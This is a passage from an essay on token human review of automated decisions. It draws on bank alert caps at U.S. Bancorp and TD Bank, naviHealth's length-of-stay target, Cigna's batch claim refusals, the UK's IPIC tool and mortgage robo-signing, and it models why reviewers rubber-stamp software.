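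Officials also began to conceal the caps. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned them against limiting monitoring to fit the size of the staff, yet officials did not disclose the caps when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. A new head of the programme arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed scores chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. When the new head and a colleague prepared a presentation for the chief executive that year, the chief compliance officer removed its references to the caps.

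Even the check on the software was symbolic. The OCC had recommended an independent validation of SearchSpace, but the employee who managed the system prepared the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring him that his signature would not amount to a claim that he had validated the system. The employee wrote that an outside validation would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague was "sufficient" until the regulator forced the bank to buy one.

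The arrangement began to break down in 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank started asking about the alerts. The bank later had to reanalyse old transactions under better rules, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million in transactions. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts, 431 to money transfers by people without accounts, which the bank's software had not monitored, and 162 to high-risk customers. Each analysis covered periods of about six months, but the caps had lasted at least five years, so the full number of missed reports was probably much larger. It is hard to say how much harm the missing reports did, because a report records a bank's suspicion and does not prove a crime.

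FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps so that it could hire fewer people. FinCEN also held that appointing a compliance officer does not satisfy the law if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. A human reviewer needs nearly the same things for the review to be more than symbolic.

### Did the saving pay?

U.S. Bancorp's penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. By 2018 the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about 200 more than during the years of the caps. Assuming each of those 200 would have cost $100,000 a year, the bank had saved about $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. On these figures, understaffing the review would have saved money on average only if the bank's chance of getting caught was less than about one in six.

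This estimate could be off in either direction, because the penalties also covered other failures, including years of service to a customer whom a jury later convicted of running a fraudulent lending business, and the bank would not have needed all 200 extra people in 2009. But the bet was better for the managers than for the bank. A manager who holds down staffing costs gets the credit in that year's budget, while the penalty may arrive after he has moved on. In this case, though, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 in 2020 for failing to act on warnings about the caps and the staffing. Paul, Weiss describe this as the first time FinCEN had penalized a bank compliance officer for such failures. ACFCS, the financial crime specialists' association, reported that some people thought the fine might even be illegal, because in their view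 only the anti-money-laundering officer and the board answer for gaps in the programme.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its executives followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which was supposed to keep every department's budget, including the one for detecting money laundering, the same from year to year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), spending on the American programme was lower in the 2021 fiscal year than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26 percent. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the automated system did not monitor 92 percent of transactions by number, or 74 percent by value, which amounted to $18.3 trillion.

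Most of this was a lack of monitoring rather than thin review. TD's software never screened most cheques or domestic electronic transfers between banks, so no investigator could review them. The 92 percent also included many low-risk transactions, so it does not mean that the bank missed 92 percent of the suspicious ones.

The number of alerts determines how many reviewers a bank needs, so managers can cut the cost of review without hurrying anybody by having the software raise fewer alerts. Prosecutors found that the few changes TD Bank made to its monitoring rules almost always reduced the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them, and that the bank did this on purpose. An outsider who measured only the time TD's investigators spent on each alert would have missed most of the saving.

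In 2020, TD took a cheap approach to monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, by adding its payments to two existing rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal customers only if they received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so customers could hardly ever trigger the rules. In 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was using these rules to monitor Zelle.

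Staff who did review alerts also ran short of time. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes long backlogs from 2016 to 2019. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported that the unit was short more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended waiting before deciding whether to hire. This manager later became the officer responsible for the whole American programme, and listed developing it within the flat budget as an "accomplishment" in annual self-assessments. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

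TD's executives knew about the U.S. Bancorp case, but the competitor's penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars evidently did not change what TD was willing to spend. In February 2018 the same officer, then deputy, told an oversight committee that TD tested below every threshold, unlike another American bank that had just settled with prosecutors. The prosecutors do not name that bank, but the date and details match U.S. Bancorp. By then TD had effectively stopped its tests because of other priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022 it tested one of about 40 rules.

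TD itself paid far more, including $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. The OCC also capped the assets of TD's American banks at $434 billion until they fix the programme. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggested that this limit on growth might hurt TD more than the fines. An asset cap gives a bank a reason to keep paying for review after it has paid its fines.

### What adequate review costs now

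TD Bank's recent spending gives some idea of how much money thin review saves. The bank spent $561 million on repairing its American compliance programme in 2026 and expects to spend between $350 million and $400 million the following year, according to Head Topics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts*. These sums include technology and catching up on years of neglect, so they overstate the cost of routine review.

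In October 2026, American regulators imposed penalties of about $1.2 billion on Bank of America for similar failures. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the order, FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. When the bank finally lowered its thresholds, it expected the number of investigations to double and projected that it would need about 750 more people. Its own tests had repeatedly found suspicious activity below the thresholds, but in 2021 it adjusted the system for "case load reduction" and described some loss of reports as "permissible".

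Eight years after U.S. Bancorp's settlement, regulators were penalizing a larger bank for ignoring the same kind of test. These cases show that large, closely supervised companies don't always pay for proper review. Because all of the cases came to light through enforcement, we can't tell from them how many banks do.

### How far alerts resemble AI decisions

In a bank's monitoring programme and at the claims office, software sorts many cases and people are supposed to correct its mistakes. In both, the institution pays for the reviewers' time while other people bear most of the harm from those mistakes. SearchSpace's age matters little here, since a manager faces the same choice about how much review to pay for whether the alerts come from simple rules or a modern language model.

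When review time runs out, a bank can limit the number of alerts and let the transactions below the cut-off go through. The claims office needs a signature on every refusal, so it cannot leave cases out of the queue without either paying them or breaking its rule. It will save money by giving each file less time. Health insurers such as Cigna, whose doctors signed refusals that software had sorted, therefore resemble the claims office more than any bank does. The U.S. Bancorp case is good evidence that managers let staffing determine how much gets reviewed, but weaker evidence about what a reviewer does when she has six seconds for a file.

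The people harmed also differ. A missed report about money laundering hurts crime victims who may have no connection with the bank and will never learn of the alert. The insurer's customer knows he was not paid and can appeal, so the insurer probably bears a larger share of the harm from its errors. But banks have examiners who visit regularly and can demand minutes and memos. An employer that uses software to reject job applicants has no such examiner, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it dropped an embarrassing test.

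A recent case is closer to review of AI decisions. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes a May 2026 OCC order about a bank that used an automated system to sort its alerts. The system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to a person. The bank had automated part of the review itself, which is a predictable next step when review is the largest remaining cost. But someone then has to pay for checking the alerts that the system closes.

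### The managers' defence

Managers can reply that every control has a finite budget. No bank can investigate every transaction, and time spent on weak alerts leaves less for strong ones. Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* quotes a version of this reply from the bank, which said it had invested billions of dollars and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime.

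U.S. Bank's managers had a reasonable argument at first for cutting the monthly alerts from the scoring system. They usually said they wanted investigators to concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find something suspicious. The later reanalysis gives this some support, since it produced only one report for about every eleven additional alerts. The below-threshold tests found much higher rates, probably because they sampled alerts just under the cut-off, which should be the most promising of those the bank ignored. Each additional hour of review finds less as a bank moves further down the list.

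A sensible budget would stop when investigating one more alert costs more than it is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investigator costs $60 an hour and spends three hours on each alert. A report then costs $720 if a quarter of the alerts lead to one, and about $2,000 if one in eleven does. The reports that FinCEN attributed to suppressed alerts covered about $208,000 in transactions on average. The harm that timely reports would have prevented is a different amount, and might be small if the police never used them. Still, a bank would have to value a report very little to think $720 was too much, and U.S. Bank's own tests implied a cost of $720 or less per report for the alerts just below its cut-off.

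The defence is therefore sound in general but weak here. A limited budget justifies skipping the cases least likely to matter, but not setting the number of investigators first and then treating whatever they could handle as the right amount of review.

Concealment weakens the defence further, though less than it may seem, because the OCC objected to numerical limits on alerts and even managers who thought their budget sensible had a reason to hide the limits. But if they had believed that alerts below the cut-off were not worth investigating, the below-threshold tests would have been the best evidence to show the regulator. They stopped the tests because the results suggested that those alerts were worth investigating.

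## Reviewers rewarded for agreeing with the system

A reviewer with plenty of time for each file may still approve nearly everything if agreeing is safer for her than disagreeing. Her employer judges her through a ranking, a target, a yearly appraisal or a manager's opinion, and she soon learns which decisions lead to awkward questions. If only overrides do, she has a reason to confirm proposals she believes are wrong. A manager with a tight budget may like this arrangement, because a scorecard can limit overrides without cutting staff.

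### The reviewer's own calculation

Suppose the employee at the claims office reads a proposed refusal and thinks the software may be wrong. She loses points for anything she wants to avoid, such as a bad appraisal or an hour of extra work, and the numbers here are invented. If the office finds out that she decided wrongly, she loses 100 points, whether she agreed with the software or overrode it. The office discovers only 2 percent of her wrong agreements, because a wrong refusal comes to light only if the customer appeals and wins. It discovers 50 percent of her wrong overrides, because the log marks each override and an auditor can trace the payment. She also loses 1 point for the extra work of each override.

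Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the software is wrong. If she agrees, she loses 0.02 × 100 × *p* = 2*p* points on average. If she overrides, she loses 0.5 × 100 × (1 − *p*) + 1 = 51 − 50*p*. She loses less by overriding only when *p* is above 51/52, or about 98 percent. If she is 90 percent sure that the customer deserves his money, she loses 1.8 points on average by agreeing and 6 by overriding, so she refuses him.

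If the office discovered half of all wrong agreements and half of all wrong overrides, her expected penalty for agreeing would be 50*p*, and she should override whenever she was more than 51 percent sure that the system was wrong. In general, she should override when *p* is greater than (*oC* + *w*) / ((*a* + *o*)*C*), where *C* is the penalty for a discovered error, *a* and *o* are the chances that the office discovers a wrong agreement and a wrong override, and *w* is the extra work of overriding.

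| Situation | Wrong agreements discovered | Wrong overrides discovered | Extra work | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | 1 point | 98% |
| Overriding is as quick as agreeing | 2% | 50% | none | 96% |
| A supervisor checks every override | 2% | 100% | 1 point | 99% |
| The office finds more wrong agreements | 10% | 50% | 1 point | 85% |
| The office finds both errors equally often | 50% | 50% | 1 point | 51% |
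| Overriding takes more work | 2% | 50% | 3 points | Certainty is not enough |

In the last row, she should agree even when she knows the software is wrong. Agreeing with a mistake loses her only 2 points on average, so she has no reason to override if the burden of doing so is worth more than that. Harsher discipline would barely help. If the penalty for either error rose from 100 points to 1,000, she would still need to be 96 percent sure the software was wrong before overriding it.

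The effect on customers can be large. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 proposed refusals carefully and accurately estimates how likely each is to be wrong. She sees a 2 percent chance of a mistake in each of 900, 60 percent in each of 60, 90 percent in each of 30 and 99 percent in each of 10, so about 91 refusals are wrong. If she overrides only when she is more than 98 percent sure of a mistake, she reverses 10 and leaves about 81 wrong refusals in place. If 51 percent is enough, she reverses 100, about 27 of them wrongly, and misses about 18 mistakes, so about 45 of the 1,000 decisions end up wrong.

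She sees the mistakes and confirms them anyway, so automation bias plays no part here. The calculation assumes that she cares only about her own points. If each wrong refusal she signed troubled her as much as losing 20 points, whether or not anyone found out, she would override when she was more than about 71 percent sure that a refusal was wrong. Conscience can offset much of the pressure to agree, but a conscientious reviewer gets a worse score than a colleague who cares only about points.

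### How scorecards and screens favour agreement

An office can score reviewers on how closely their decisions match the software's proposals. This penalizes a sound override as much as a bad one, so it has the same effect in the calculation as extra work. If each override takes 5 points off her score, the employee does best by never overriding, because agreeing with a mistake loses her only 2 points on average.

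Some offices may reward agreement by accident because they count it as accuracy. To measure how often reviewers make mistakes, a manager needs correct answers to compare their decisions with, and finding those takes an expert's time. The software's proposals are already available for every file, so she may use them instead. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who corrects exactly those 50 then scores 95 percent and one who confirms every proposal scores 100, though the manager may sincerely believe she is rewarding quality.

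Speed quotas favour whichever decision is quicker, and in the claims office overriding the system takes far longer than clicking to agree with it. If both took equally long, a quota would make reviewers hurry but would not push them towards agreement.

Review screens often require reasons only when the reviewer disagrees. She can confirm a decision with one click, but to reject it she must fill in a text box. This makes an override more work. It also makes the office more likely to discover a wrong override, because an auditor can find fault with the written reasons, while an agreement leaves him nothing to read.

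Supervisor sign-off has a similar effect, because the supervisor examines every override but no agreements. It also means the reviewer can only request an override. The supervisor usually has a target of her own, and she may blame a run of overrides on the reviewer before she suspects the software. The reviewer may then stop asking, even if the supervisor has never refused a request.

### The one percent target at naviHealth

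The best-documented dispute over a target of this kind concerns naviHealth. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

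naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. In a series of articles for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how it works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software compares these with records of six million earlier patients and gives an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. The case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress and either supports more care or recommends that payment stop. A doctor employed by naviHealth makes the final decision to refuse payment.

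Ross and Herman obtained internal documents setting out case managers' performance goals. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the software predicted. For 2023, the goal fell to less than 1 percent. It applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the software allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay just under 101 days in total. A presentation showed staff their monthly results against the target.

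The target left very little room for judgment. One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited, and the software estimated 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days, which one patient with a slow-healing wound could use up.

Even a case manager who gave every patient exactly the right stay would often miss such a target by chance. Suppose the software's estimates are right on average, but the stays patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). About 46 percent of the time, a group of 27 patients would then need over 1 percent more days than the software estimated. Over a year with 540 patients, the case manager would still miss the target about three times in ten.

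Patients who left early improved a case manager's figures. The document for 2023 counted "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. These presumably lowered the total, so a patient who became sicker and returned to hospital would have left the case manager more days for other patients.

A naviHealth spokesperson did not deny to Ross and Herman that the target existed. The spokesperson said that it was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked for the reasons when employees missed it. The company said it did not judge employees on this figure alone or apply it to an individual patient's care. The documents and the company's reply make it close to certain that naviHealth had the target.

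The evidence about punishment is weaker, because it comes from former employees. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She also said she had missed paperwork deadlines because her caseload had caused her to fall behind. Two other former case managers, whom STAT did not name, gave similar accounts of the pressure. Staff from an earlier period told Ross and Herman that managers questioned repeated attempts to extend care and suggested retraining. These accounts agree, but former employees who speak to reporters may not be typical of a workforce of about 2,000 case managers.

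UnitedHealth denies that any of this led to wrongful refusals. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers told a federal court that case managers may approve care but only doctors may refuse it, after an individual review that does not rely on nH Predict. On this account, the formal rule favours the patient, since a case manager can extend a stay without a doctor.

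But this rule would not stop the target from influencing a case manager. Each extension she approves uses up some of her allowance, but she can instead pass the decision to a doctor. Lynch and her colleagues said that doctors refused most of the extensions they requested. The memorandum also confirms that case managers use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of a patient's need for care, although it says that they choose the final dates by clinical judgment. So even by the company's account, the software influences when someone considers whether payment should stop.

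In June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the nH Predict software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Ross and Herman found records in which a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate while asserting that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the seventeenth day. More than a year later, a federal judge found that she was owed payment for over three weeks of treatment. The case contradicts any claim that doctors never used the estimate, but it does not show how common this was or that it continued under UnitedHealth.

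Ross and Herman documented the target for case managers but reported no equivalent for doctors. They did report that in 2021, when a supervisor answered complaints about one doctor who kept rejecting requests for more care, the supervisor told staff that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A company manager said that naviHealth knew of no such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case.

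### What the lawsuit has established so far

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the software's predictions. They cite STAT's articles for the 1 percent target and the discipline, so the complaint adds no independent evidence on these points.

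The complaint's best-known figures are weak. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate because, "upon information and belief", more than 90 percent of refusals are reversed when patients appeal. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case, so their success rate cannot be applied to all refusals. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but this figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. If both figures were right, about 0.18 percent of refusals would have been shown to be wrong on appeal, and we would know little about the rest.

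Several of the plaintiffs lost appeals to the outside contractors that review such refusals. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost repeatedly, while Glennette Kell won her first appeal and lost the next. These losses do not prove that the refusals were right. Dolores Millam, whose case Ross and Herman describe, also lost at that stage, but a judge then ordered her insurer to pay for her whole stay of nearly three months.

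Low appeal rates matter more for the reviewer's incentives than for the software's accuracy. If only 0.2 percent of wrong refusals were discovered, a reviewer in the hypothetical claims office would lose an average of 0.2 points by agreeing with a mistake, so even 1 point of extra work would stop her from overriding it. Medicare Advantage patients may well appeal more often than this. Ross and Herman report almost 150,000 requests for review in 2022, 58 percent more than in 2020.

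In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would decide insurance claims.

UnitedHealth then resisted handing over its records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined naviHealth staff. On March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce these records, back to November 2017, for the case managers and doctors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The magistrate judge called the documents about case managers "directly relevant" to the plaintiffs' claims, but refused a wider request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth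 employees. She also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the software's source code.

The order settles only what the plaintiffs may see. The judge left the main dispute, whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, for a later stage. She also cited a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The figure does not show how much of the increase, if any, came from a target, because naviHealth's arrival changed the staff and procedures as well as the software. Nor does it show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

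The court later gave UnitedHealth until April 29 to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026), and the court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. No court has yet found that the target caused a wrongful refusal. The evaluation records should show whether managers punished case managers for extending care and whether doctors also had targets.

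### Reasons to reject, none to accept

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies rules to migrants' records and recommends cases for staff to consider for action, in order of priority. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. It reported in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that both features push officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

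The rule on explanations is better evidence than the time limits because it makes one answer more work than the other. Their effect is less clear. A longer period for changing a rejection gives a supervisor more time to press for an acceptance, but it also makes rejecting less final, which might encourage a hesitant official to reject.

The Home Office's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. It said that accepting one does not trigger any action, because an official must still enter the action in a separate casework system. It also said that IPIC only suggests which case to deal with next and does not recommend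 whether to grant or refuse an application. Privacy International, however, points to training materials that mention recommendations about deportations and bail conditions.

The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description. But he was ruling on whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, and he did not decide whether the tool was lawful or whether its design influenced officials.

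If the department is right that it sets no targets, officials using IPIC don't face the strongest pressure to agree that reviewers faced in the naviHealth case. But even an official who expects no penalty for either kind of mistake has less work to do if she accepts a recommendation, because rejecting it means filling in the explanation box. Her only reason to do that extra work is then her concern for the migrant. That may be enough for most officials when a recommendation looks plainly wrong, since typing a sentence takes little effort, but it may not be enough in a doubtful case near the end of a long day. The department checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules each year, which could find a faulty rule but would not show how carefully officials read the recommendations. Privacy International's analysis does not give the share of recommendations that officials reject.

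In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which officials use to review electronic tagging. In *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International argues that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. An organization that represents migrants in such cases said in Privacy International's announcement that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. This confirms that the design lets officials do so, but it doesn't show that they failed to think about the decisions. As of May 30, 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint recorded no outcome.

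### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could get. A clerk conducted a computerized interview, the software assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. Clerks changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

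The report attributes this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. The first two affect the reviewer's incentives, because overriding the system takes extra work and risks a penalty. Belief in the software's objectivity is closer to automation bias, and better incentives might not change it. The 0.58 percent figure doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

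Like any override rate, the figure also doesn't show how many mistakes the clerks missed. The software probably made many mistakes, because it had only a short interview to go on, but there was no agreed right answer to check its profiles against. Clerks could also disagree without recording an override. They ran the interview, so a clerk who thought someone needed more help could have steered the answers towards a better profile.

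### The case for measuring agreement

Managers can defend these measures by arguing that people who decide alone decide inconsistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) an insurance company that asked its claims adjusters to value the same claims independently. Two adjusters' valuations typically differed by 43 percent. Customers can fairly complain if their payment depends on who opens their file, and scoring all adjusters against the same benchmark should bring their decisions closer together.

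Asking for reasons only when someone departs from a standard is also common outside automated systems. American federal judges must give specific written reasons when they sentence someone outside the range in the federal guidelines, which exist partly to reduce differences between judges. Reasons for overrides can also show engineers where their software fails. Reviewers who had to explain thousands of routine agreements would probably paste the same sentence each time.

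naviHealth had a further argument. Nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients for longer than necessary, and one former case manager who supported the use of nH Predict told Ross and Herman that most patients want to go home and face less risk of infection there. A case manager who extends every stay can do harm too.

These are good reasons to measure how much reviewers differ from one another, but weaker reasons to measure how much they differ from the software, because that measure also penalizes them for noticing real differences between patients. An office that wanted consistency could give the same file to two reviewers and compare their answers, without using the software's proposal as the standard.

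naviHealth's target was a poor tool for consistency. Because it applied to a case manager's patients as a group, she could meet it by giving one patient ten days too many and another ten too few. It did limit the total number of days for which insurers paid. The company's defence that it did not apply the target to individual patients makes the target sound less harsh, but it also means that the target could not have made the treatment of similar patients more alike.

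A better argument for making overrides somewhat harder is that reviewers may be overconfident. If staff who feel 90 percent sure that the software is wrong are right only half the time, a careful manager would not want them to override it whenever they feel 51 percent sure. She could test their judgment and deliberately set a higher threshold. In the invented claims office, the 98 percent threshold comes mostly from how rarely customers appeal, which has nothing to do with how good the reviewers are.

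## A nominal reviewer as a way to satisfy or escape the law

A reviewer who confirms every proposal still gives her employer a person's signature, which software cannot provide. Some laws allow only a person to make certain decisions, so an institution that uses software needs somebody to sign. Other laws apply only when software decides alone, so a signature can keep them from applying.

Suppose that one state lets only licensed adjusters refuse insurance claims. A claims office there hires an adjuster to confirm refusals in batches. In a neighbouring state, customers can demand a fresh review if software alone refused their claims. The claims office there also has an adjuster confirm refusals in batches, then tells customers that the rule does not cover them. Unlike a ceremony, which would fail if the public stopped believing in it, this legal formality works as long as it fits the wording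 of the law, even if nobody believes that the adjusters read the files.

If institutions keep human reviewers for legal reasons, reviewers should appear where a person's involvement makes a legal difference and be missing elsewhere, even if the software makes just as many mistakes there.

### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handled this requirement. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system uses a list of tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim is for a test or treatment not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks it for refusal. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review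 claims, then signs the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty took about ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000. This would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed, but about five years of full-time work at five minutes a file.

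PxDx fits the prediction about where reviewers appear. Cigna pays matching claims automatically, and doctors sign only the refusals, which are the decisions that state rules reserve for them. This is weak evidence of a legal motive, because a wrong refusal also hurts a patient more than a wrong payment does, which is another reason to involve a doctor. A former executive who helped conceive the system gave more direct evidence. He told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", so they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. He spoke anonymously, and Cigna has not confirmed his account.

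The requirement for a doctor's review had previously protected patients by making refusals expensive. A nurse and then a doctor would look at a claim, and former executives said that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna found it less expensive to pay the bill. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Officials estimated that Cigna would refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and would save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would lose $65 on each of those refusals, but with a review that took one click it would keep nearly all of the $135. Cigna added the test. Token review therefore weakened the checks on existing refusals and also made thousands of new ones worthwhile.

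Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system at Cigna, told ProPublica that it screened out care the company considered unnecessary or even harmful, and that making doctors review each refusal by hand would add expense without improving efficiency. His defence has some force, because if doctors drew up the list carefully, medical judgment went into it, and a second doctor may add little to a case that plainly fails the test.

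But the list could be wrong about a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. Seven months later, an independent reviewer ruled that the test was necessary. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal PxDx refusals, so it would rarely have learned of such mistakes. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the state requires doctors to judge each case flexibly, and that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's matches would find it hard to comply.

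Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Its lawyers later called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission matters more than the dispute over the word, because state rules leave decisions about medical necessity to doctors.

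### What a judge made of the button

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors had made the decisions, since the patients' own complaint described doctors using PxDx to refuse claims.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, which he wrote would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He concluded that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even assuming Cigna had wide discretion to interpret its own plans.

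Drozd reached the same view of a California statute under which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that if doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients claim, they cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also reasoned that the statute makes insurers likely to pay more claims. The nerve test shows how a quick signature could undo that effect.

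Drozd ruled in March 2025, before either side had to prove its case, so he had to take the patients' main allegations as true. He let their claims about Cigna's method of review go ahead but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients, who had offered no evidence to rebut Cigna's.

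A third named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for November 30, 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. A similar case has been before a federal court in Connecticut since November 2023 (Law360, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al*, 2023). No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors did more than click when reviewing claims.

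### Sworn statements that nobody had checked

American mortgage companies had used signatures in much the same way a few years earlier. In about half the states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims to know the facts from the company's records. When the housing market collapsed after 2007, lenders needed hundreds of thousands of affidavits.

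In depositions in 2009 and 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without personal knowledge of what they stated. That left him about a minute for each. If checking each one properly had taken an hour, GMAC would have needed about 60 people to do his job. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. Employees of other large lenders gave similar testimony, and newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

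In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. About $20 billion was relief for borrowers, such as smaller debts and cheaper loans, and the rest was cash. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 got a little under $1,500 each. The total overstates what robo-signing cost the banks, because the settlement also covered lost paperwork, improper fees and other misconduct, and some of the relief may have gone to borrowers whose debts the banks would have reduced anyway.

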